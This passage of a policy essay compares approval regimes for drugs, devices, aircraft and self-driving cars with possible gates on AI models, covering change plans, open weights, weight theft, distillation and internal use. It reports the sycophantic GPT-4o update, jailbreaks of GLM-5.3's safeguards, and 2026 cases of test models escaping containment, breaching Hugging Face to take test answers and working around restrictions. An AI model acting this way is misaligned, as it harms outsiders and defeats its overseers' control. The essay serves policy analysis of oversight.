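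The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI raised the possibility of a similar exchange, with less certainty required before sale and more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues strongly for it. A study before sale measures one version in one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid to help companies get such devices authorized, and it says openly that the exchange would save its clients money. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has previously offered to accept data collected after sale in place of some certainty beforehand, but in her firm's experience has been reluctant to do so.

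Provisional permission has the same weakness as accelerated approval for drugs. Companies may be slow to finish gathering the evidence, and doctors may not want to give up a product they already use. A permission that expires unless the company supplies the evidence would keep some pressure on the company.

California has approved driverless cars in stages since 2018. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing with nobody at the wheel, and a third for deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. A company cannot charge passengers during tests, and it needs a separate permit from the state's utilities commission to run a paid taxi service. An applicant for a deployment permit must define the roads, speeds and weather in which its cars can drive themselves, and certify that it has tested them under those conditions.

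A self-driving car company must get the DMV's approval before extending the limits on where and in what conditions its cars may drive, for example to another city or to faster roads. Software updates within those limits generally do not need a new permit, so the company can fix how its cars handle a junction without waiting. The limits work because a car can check where it is, how fast it is going and whether it is raining. A chatbot has no equally reliable way to tell whether a request falls outside its permitted uses.

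A regulator can also move a product back to an earlier stage. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, which stopped its service to the public. It let the company continue testing with safety drivers, which left it able to find and correct the fault.

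### A change plan for a chatbot

Suppose a regulator has approved a hosted chatbot together with its safeguards, and has limited how much it may help with cyberattacks and how often it may give dangerous advice. A plan modelled on a PCCP might sort five common changes as follows, where "system instructions" means the standing text that a developer gives the model before every conversation, for instance about its tone.

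| Change | The developer may go ahead if | The developer must seek approval if |
|---|---|---|
| New system instructions | the final version passes every test and a trial with a few users raises no alarm | the instructions relax a safety rule or give the chatbot a new purpose |
| Safety-filter update | the filter blocks more dangerous requests without refusing too many ordinary ones, and the developer reports the change within a day | the filter lets through requests that the old one blocked |
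| Further training | the data, methods and amount of computing stay within the plan, and the results stay within the original limits | a dangerous ability exceeds its limit, or the method is not in the plan |
| New tool | the tool only looks up or calculates information, and the chatbot passes the tests while using it | the tool can spend money, send messages or control other computers |
| New base model | never under the plan | always, though some earlier evidence may still be useful |

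The second row follows drug law, which lets a company strengthen a warning before the FDA has reviewed it. But a stricter filter can also refuse more harmless requests, as programmers found with Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5. The last row treats a new base model much as the FAA treats a new aircraft design. A developer might call its new model "further training" of the old one to avoid this, so the plan would need a limit on computing power or on gains in ability.

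A product built on another developer's model can also change without any action by the company that makes the product. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA has asked how device makers should detect such changes, and is considering responses ranging from a note in the maker's own records to approval before the change takes effect. Innolitics has suggested repeating a set of tests every night, and advises companies to negotiate contracts that fix the model version and require notice of updates. Performance can also drift when nobody has altered the software. Lenz points out that current quality rules call for new checks after a design change, so nothing might prompt a device maker to retest when only the patients or the questions change.

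### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The plan's main weakness is that the kind of change is a poor predictor of the size of its effect. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The company intended the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model became sycophantic, flattering users, agreeing with their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

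OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked useful separately, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. During training, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on whether users had clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new score and the other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

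OpenAI tested the combined model before release, as IMDRF advises device makers to do. The model scored well on the standard tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the other results, a decision it later called wrong.

Under the specimen plan, the update would have counted as further training, and the developer could probably have released it without asking anyone. Requiring a regulator's approval might not have stopped it either, since the regulator would have seen the same good results. A test for sycophancy might have caught the fault. OpenAI did not run one, but it could have foreseen the need because its own published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. A regulator could require developers to test their models against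 every such rule they publish, but this would not cover faults that nobody has thought to forbid.

Outsiders could not easily tell which part of the product caused the flattery. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the system instructions from before and after the withdrawal, and pointed to differences that might explain it, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI mainly blamed training. A regulator would need access to the training records as well as the finished chatbot to settle such a question.

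OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. It also concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". If regulators took that literally, they would have to review every update, and developers would delay useful fixes or combine them into one large release, which would be harder to test.

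The repair shows why a plan needs to allow emergency changes without prior permission. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday, 27 April, and changed the system instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If it had needed permission for the new instructions, hundreds of millions of people might have kept using the faulty model while officials reviewed the application. Returning to the last approved version requires no new evidence, so a plan could let a developer do that at any time and report it afterwards, provided the developer still controls the copies people are using.

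## What does a gate hold back when copies cost almost nothing?

A company that wanted to sell a drug without approval would have to make every pill, ship it and find someone to dispense it, and the authorities could notice at each step. But anyone who has an AI model's weights can copy them in minutes and send them abroad electronically, and the copy works as well as the original.

### Who enforces the gate on drugs and aircraft

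The FDA inspects domestic and foreign drug factories and can have unapproved shipments stopped at the border. Pharmacists need a prescription from a licensed doctor to dispense most powerful medicines, and insurers pay only for recognised products. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug enforcement agencies at several levels of government look for unauthorised production.

An aircraft is even harder to hide. It needs a runway and a licensed pilot, it must display its airworthiness certificate on board, and insurers rarely cover a flight without a valid certificate.

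Most of the doctors, insurers and airport staff who help enforce the rules on drugs, medical devices and aircraft don't work for the regulator. Few people are in a similar position to enforce rules on AI. Customs officers don't see downloads, and a company that runs a free model on its own computers doesn't need a doctor's prescription or an insurer's payment.

### Recalling a hosted model and recalling weights

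When the poisonous "elixir" of 1937 began killing patients, the FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Drug recalls are better organised now, but they still depend on pharmacies and patients checking their shelves.

A hosted model is much easier to withdraw. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o within about a day, and Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5 for every user within hours of the government's order. A company can't take back what the model has already produced, such as working attack code, but it can stop the model from producing more.

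A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban abusers, improve its safeguards or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Users can also remove the safeguards. The chairs of two US House committees say that doing this to one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. But permanent release benefits honest users, because no developer or government can suddenly take away a model they have downloaded and depend on.

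A provisional release with close monitoring, like the learner's permit proposed for medical AI in Britain, therefore suits a hosted model. If monitoring reveals a fault, the regulator can send the model back to an earlier stage. Monitoring might reveal the same fault in an open-weight model, but nobody could act on it, so the full review has to come before release. Testers should remove the model's safeguards and retrain it before testing it, because an attacker can do both.

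American practice is closer to the reverse. The White House's voluntary process reviews some closed models (those whose developers keep the weights) but reportedly hasn't yet covered open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Some Chinese developers already release their models in stages that a regulator could use. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. In between, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exercises, whereas the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Moonshot planned a similar gap of about a week and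 a half for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

In August another Chinese company, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Selected security firms tested it in the meantime. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, later used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). A longer delay would probably not have solved the problem, since better safeguards can be removed just as easily. A regulator would do better to spend the hosted period measuring what the model can do,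 and then make a separate and final decision about the weights.

### Four ways round the gate

One risk is that someone steals the model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, so at one byte each the model takes up 320 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about 43 minutes. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take about three days, and staff would have a better chance of noticing. Anthropic has used such limits since 2025.

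Weights can also leak from people who have permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. A drug trial can lose a few pills this way without much harm to the public, because pills are much harder to copy than weights.

A developer can imitate a rival's hosted model without breaking in, by putting many questions to it and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to do this to American models. According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, such copies lack the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese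 models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.1. A gate that delays a hosted model's release also delays its imitators, because they need the model's answers.

Other developers may also reach the same ability on their own. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. Two drug companies that discover the same molecule each need approval to sell it, and a market gate for AI could likewise cover every developer in the country.

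An American regulator could forbid companies from offering GLM-5.3 to the American public, but it couldn't stop a foreign developer such as Z.ai from publishing the weights in China. One download is then enough to start copies circulating in the United States.

### What the House committees found

Two Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released the joint report on 20 November 2026. They found that American companies, from startups to very large firms, are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The detailed evidence comes from three companies, so it doesn't establish how common the practice is, and the chairs say much of the use is hard to track.

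IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had paid the developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them.

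A rule against selling unapproved models would not cover models that are given away. The gate would have to cover free distribution or restrict which models businesses may run. Restricting businesses would also be hard to enforce, since a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

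Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by how much earlier a closed model reached the open-weight model's test score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such measurements. CAISI and the British institute make their own, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent one.

| Date of measurement | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
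|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | Leading models, on average | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | General ability | Leading models since January, on average | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
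| December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |

The results depend heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the shorter lag may understate how far behind open-weight models are. All these measurements start from the day a closed model was released. Leading companies have stronger models they haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing models than the table suggests.

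The estimates for GLM-5.3 show how much this uncertainty matters. The House chairs, citing an American developer, say GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was five months older. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months, if counted back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, would put the model only at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed.

The cost of running a model with a given ability falls quickly. AISI compared the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier that did about equally well on AISI's short hacking tasks. On the tasks that both solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek cost $0.28, about 45 times less. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models released up to a year earlier.

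### What a delay is worth

Critics can reasonably ask why a government should hold back a model if anyone will be able to download a similar one within months. The answer depends on who can use the model during the delay.

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of computer networks. Anthropic says they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later, which is a considerable benefit from a temporary restriction. But a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them.

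A long review can also backfire when foreign developers are close behind, and early access for defenders is then worth more than a long wait for everyone. Suppose a company finishes a closed model in January, and a foreign rival will independently publish an equally capable open-weight model in May. If defenders get the closed model in January and the public gets it in April, defenders have three months to prepare before attackers can use it too. If the regulator keeps it from everyone until July, attackers can download the open-weight model in May, and defenders get no head start. The 90-day review in the draft order that President Trump abandoned in May 2026 would have used up almost all of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

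Z.ai starts from the same facts but argues, according to Baptista and Chen, that small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few closed companies and their chosen partners. The argument has some force, because a programmer who maintains widely used free software may never be on a list of trusted partners. But publishing the weights gives attackers the same tool at the same time, and attackers, unlike defenders, don't have to wait for anyone to install an update.

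The value of a delay also varies with the danger. Programmers can repair software in days, but developing a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks takes much longer, so a delay of a few months would do little against a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

### Finding a training run by its computers

An unauthorized developer would have trouble hiding a frontier training run. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5. A common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. To finish in 90 days, a developer would therefore need

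6.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 21,000 chips

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With cooling, they would draw roughly 30 megawatts, about as much as 25,000 American homes. Few companies can supply so many chips, and the chip maker, the data centre and the electricity company would all know about the order. *Certified Safe* makes better tracking of computing use one of its three urgent recommendations. Tracking would show a regulator that someone was training a large model, though not what the model could do, and knowing about a run abroad doesn't give the regulator power to stop it.

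Matching an earlier model's performance takes much less computing than reaching it first. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months after GPT-5, scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index against GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which by the same calculation needs only about 1,900 chips and less than 3 megawatts. That is below the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

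The trend is an old one. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. If that continues, the cost of matching a model that took $100 million to train is

$100 million × 2^(−*t*/8)

after *t* months. That gives $12.5 million after two years and about $1.6 million after four, even if chips get no cheaper. A regulator could lower its reporting threshold to keep up, but it would then have to watch many more companies and universities, most of them doing harmless work. Tracking can therefore support a gate on the newest abilities for some time, but it can't keep an old ability scarce.

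### The grey market in unapproved drugs

Drug regulators have never kept every unapproved drug off the market either. In the 1980s, Americans with AIDS formed buyers' clubs to import medicines that the FDA had not approved. More recently, websites began selling retatrutide, an Eli Lilly weight-loss drug, while it was still in trials. Many sellers labelled the vials "for research use only", imitating the exemption for laboratory work. The FDA sent warning letters to several of them in December 2024.

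Few people think this makes drug approval pointless, because most patients still get their medicines legally. Buyers of grey-market retatrutide can't be sure what is in the vial, their insurance won't pay for it, and customs officers can seize it. The seller also needs a chemical plant to make every new batch.

An unapproved AI model has none of these drawbacks. The copy is exact, and users can confirm this by calculating a short code from the file and comparing it with the one the developer published. The copy is also free, so a grey market would probably account for a much larger share of use in AI models than it does in drugs.

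Large companies would still have reason to comply. Airbnb and DoorDash answered the committees' questions, and they have lawyers and customers to think about, as does a hospital that declines to buy vials from a website. Complying would take time; DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded Chinese model could take six months. Criminals don't have these reasons to comply. According to public reports cited by the House chairs, someone used a free Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026.

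## What if a model does harm, or earns money, before it is released?

The law can leave research on drugs, devices and aircraft fairly free because an unapproved product seldom hurts anyone outside the trial or test flight, and because it earns its maker little. Volunteers in a drug trial have agreed to the risk, and test pilots keep away from cities. A drug company can recover at most its direct costs before approval, and an airline can't sell seats on an experimental aircraft, so drug companies and aircraft makers have a strong reason to finish their tests and apply for approval. Events in 2026 cast doubt on whether either reason for leaving research free applies to unreleased AI models.

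### Models that left the test

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, with the usual safeguards against such attacks switched off. The test ran in a closed environment, but the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and took them from its database.

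The Hugging Face breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the prototype did most of the damage. A market gate wouldn't have prevented this, because OpenAI would never have asked a regulator for permission to sell the prototype.

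Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own tests and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet although the model's instructions said it wasn't. One of the three models involved was again a prototype with no planned release. The newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but the oldest carried on. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusion.

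According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a similar test. The next month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases, some from everyday work inside the company. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said that these cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

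Nobody has reported an injury or a very large loss from any of these incidents. They matter here because the victims had not agreed to take part in a test, and most didn't know one was going on. Testing an AI model can also be riskier than selling it. A drug company starts with a small dose and watches the patient closely, whereas a developer testing for the worst a model can do removes its safeguards and tells it to attack. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the break-ins.

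### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October how they contain and test their models. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

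Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these tests. The argument that it doesn't relies on the Act's definitions as well as its research exemption. A legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that reading, OpenAI's prototype was never a regulated model. The research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that refers to tests a company plans to run in such conditions, and nobody planned for these tests to take place there.

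The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This works well for a model that eventually goes on sale, since the developer can't assess its risks properly without starting early, but less well for a model that is never sold. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models a company keeps to itself may fall under the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

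The Commission's best argument may be that GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped with the break-in, was a commercial model. It couldn't make that argument if the next incident involved only a prototype. Some of its powers, such as recall, would also achieve little against a model that nobody outside the company has, and OpenAI has already shut its prototype down. The FDA, by contrast, can stop a drug trial while it is running.

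### The danger of internal use

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a powerful model can be dangerous even if its developer doesn't distribute it. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may act against its developer's wishes while running on the company's own computers. By the time testers examine a model just before release, staff may have been using it for weeks or months. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to tell outsiders more about their unreleased models.

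*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, adds two longer-term worries. The first is that if a company uses each model to help build the next, abilities may grow faster than the staff can check them, and a model with hidden faults might pass those faults on to its successor. The second is that a company that kept a far superior model to itself could gain great economic or political power before governments knew the model existed.

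The incidents of 2026 support METR's main point, since the models did harm before or without release, but they provide little evidence for or against Apollo's larger fears. In a September follow-up, Anthropic called Claude's behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers wanted, but found that the models had kept trying to solve the exercises they were given and had not hidden what they did. But in one experiment, researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked.

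### What an unreleased model is worth

A drug that cannot yet be sold is worth little to its maker beyond the prospect of future sales, but an unreleased AI model can write its developer's software, run experiments and help train its successor. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to some internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research.

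Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. The result also concerns tasks with clear instructions, and models may improve faster at these than in general usefulness. A few days later, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress.

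If METR is right, a delay before release hurts the public more than it hurts the developer. Suppose a regulator takes six months to review a model and lets the developer use it internally in the meantime. Working at twice its earlier speed, the developer would make as much progress during the review as it used to make in a year, while the public would still have the old model. A longer review would widen this gap and leave outsiders knowing less about what the best models can do.

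Internal use also weakens the leverage that AI Now saw in controls on market entry, because a developer whose model fails its review could still use it internally. The developer would remain under some pressure to comply, since training a frontier model is very expensive and, without revenue from customers, it would soon have trouble paying for the next one. But it would have less reason to hurry than a drug company whose patent is running out.

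### Is a limited preview a trial or a sale?

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies (MeriTalk), which used it to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and set a price for use after that. The public couldn't buy the model, but the preview was more than an experiment, because the companies wanted the work done and would eventually pay for it.

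The closest match in drug law is expanded access, under which a company may charge patients the direct costs of an unapproved drug. A similar rule for AI previews would be practical, because an accountant could work out how much a hosted model costs to run. The rule for experimental devices would do much less to prevent early sales, because it also lets companies recover development costs. If a model cost $1 billion to train and $20 million to run for the preview, the developer could collect about $20 million under the drug rule and more than $1 billion under the device rule. The second sum might be as much as the company could have earned from an ordinary launch.

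The drug rule that lets a company publish its results but not promote the drug would be harder to copy. AI developers announce previews with test scores, which are both scientific results and advertising. Banning such announcements would raise free-speech questions and could do harm, because people who defend computer networks need to know what attackers may soon be able to do. A regulator would probably do better to limit how many customers can use a preview and how long it lasts, and to require the developer to collect evidence from it for the full review.

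None of these limits would affect a developer's own use of the model, since nobody pays for that.

### Tests that never leave the laboratory

American medicine has a long-running dispute about products that stay in-house. When a manufacturer sells a blood test as a kit, the FDA treats the kit as a medical device. But a hospital or commercial laboratory can design a test, run it on its own premises and sell only the results. From 1976 the FDA claimed authority over these laboratory-developed tests but generally chose not to use it. Laboratories had to meet federal standards for staff and procedures, but those standards do not require the kind of evidence a device maker must show before launch.

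At first these were mostly simple tests for local patients. Later, large companies used the same freedom to sell complicated genetic tests nationally. Theranos, which became notorious for unreliable blood tests, ran them in its own laboratories and obtained FDA clearance for only one. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased in regulation of such tests as medical devices over four years. The agency estimated that about 1,200 laboratories offered some 80,000 of them.

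On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down. He held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service, whereas Congress gave the FDA power over physical products that companies distribute. The FDA didn't appeal, and it restored the old text in September. Laboratories had warned that the rule would make them drop useful tests for rare diseases. They could also point out that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, university laboratories had to wait for emergency authorization to use their own tests while the government's test was faulty.

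A hosted AI model works much like such a laboratory, since customers send a question and get an answer while the product stays with the company. A law against "distributing" unapproved models might therefore miss ChatGPT. Legislators could avoid this by covering services explicitly, as China's Measures do. They would have to decide separately whether to cover internal use, where the answers stay in the company too.

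A "research" label doesn't reliably show how a product is used either. Manufacturers can sell chemicals and instruments "for research use only" without the usual device review, and clinical laboratories have often bought them to diagnose patients. In 2011 the FDA proposed that manufacturers stop selling these products to laboratories they know will use them for diagnosis. Laboratories and manufacturers objected, and the FDA dropped the idea from its final guidance in 2013, though it can still consider how a company markets and supports a product. An AI developer could easily call a commercial service a "research preview", so a regulator would have to look at what customers do with it.

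RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a 2026 article in which Scott Gottlieb, who headed the FDA from 2017 to 2019, asks Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Gottlieb thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. His idea suits hospitals because their doctors are already responsible for the patients, and licensing bodies and insurers already supervise the doctors, whereas an AI company's programmers have no comparable supervision.

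### When the law controls the research itself

Biologists work under a different system, which covers research itself, because a dangerous microbe can escape from a laboratory before there is any product to sell. In 1974 scientists led by Paul Berg called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976.

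An institution that receives NIH money for such research must set up a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The committee checks the laboratory, the staff's training and the planned containment, such as sealed rooms or weakened organisms that can't survive outside. Some experiments need its approval before they begin, and a few also need the NIH's. As scientists gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen, the NIH relaxed the rules, and most routine genetic engineering is now exempt.

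A private company that takes no NIH money can ignore the guidelines unless a contract or a local law requires it to follow them. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress set stricter rules for the most dangerous microbes and toxins. Laboratories must register with the government before they possess these agents, and the FBI checks the people who handle them. Certain experiments need federal approval in advance. The law applies to companies as well as universities, whether or not they plan to sell anything.

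This strict control made research slower and more expensive but did not end it. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research* (Dias et al., 2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws. It found that each published paper cost roughly two to five times as much research money as before. Part of the increase may have had other causes, since the government was also greatly increasing funding for the field and many new laboratories were just starting. The study also found that researchers did not leave the field in large numbers.

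Regulators have found it hardest to control experiments that make a germ more dangerous in order to prepare for an epidemic. The American government paused funding for some of this work in 2014, allowed it again with special reviews in 2017, and ordered another pause in 2025. Tests of an AI model's hacking skill pose the same difficulty, because developers need them to judge the danger but the tests can cause harm. AI also has no equivalent of the official list of dangerous microbes. Nobody can list a model before it exists, and a developer may learn what its model can do only by testing it.

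### A gate before training

*Certified Safe* would deal with unreleased models by adding a second gate at the start. A developer that planned to use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to apply for permission to train. The application would contain:

- the model's design, training data and planned use;
- a timetable for the training and the computing power it will need;
- predictions of what the model will be able to do at several points along the way;
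- the safety measures for training and early tests;
- the security of the data centres.

During training, the developer would test the model at the agreed points and compare the results with its predictions. If the model was much more capable than expected, the regulator could demand tighter security or stop the training. A model meant only for trusted employees would still need permission for that use, though it might face fewer requirements on matters such as bias.

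The regulator would have to make its first decision before there was a product to examine. An application to test a drug on people includes results from animals, but a training application could include only forecasts and experience with earlier models. The threshold would also miss many models, including GPT-5 if Epoch AI's estimate of its training is right.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company could secretly use a model without permission, and recommends better protection for employees who report this. Drug regulators have less need of informants because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, they see trial results at roughly the same time as the company. But a handful of engineers can test and use an AI model without anybody outside the company knowing.

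### Review boards and compulsory reports

Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas would give more of the work to boards of experts, like those that review medical research. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026), they would keep the risk levels of the EU's AI Act but let boards decide which level a system belongs in. Each decision would set a precedent, so the categories could change with the technology. They would also extend the ethical rules for research to everyone an AI system may affect, including outsiders it acts on, a group that would have included Hugging Face.

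A board couldn't review each of Anthropic's 141,006 tests, but it could approve a type of test and its containment. It might have asked whether anyone had checked that the environment was offline. How well this worked would depend largely on who chose and paid the members. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had invented a surgical gel and a company to make it, and that Coast IRB, a commercial ethics board funded by fees from such companies, had approved a trial of the gel on patients. Two other boards had rejected the trial.

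Compulsory reporting would interfere least with research. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. METR has proposed that companies record every case in which an AI agent clearly defies its developers or users, and investigate the causes of the most serious ones (The Decoder). Reports would help regulators learn which precautions work, but they wouldn't prevent a dangerous test.

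Reporting duties also depend on careful drafting. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers to report certain grave events only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That wording could excuse a developer from reporting the kind of accident that the sponsors cited as a reason for the bill. Existing duties don't guarantee a report either. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the AI Act after its models left a test environment in May.

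### How much freedom would be left?

Each of these remedies takes away some of the research freedom that controlling only market entry was supposed to preserve. A company that needs permission to train a model no longer does research freely, and one that must wait for a board's approval before each new kind of test may run fewer tests, including some that would have made its models safer. Even reporting has drawbacks if secrets leak or staff avoid writing down bad news. People who supported a control on sales because it left laboratories alone could fairly object that these remedies go beyond what they supported.

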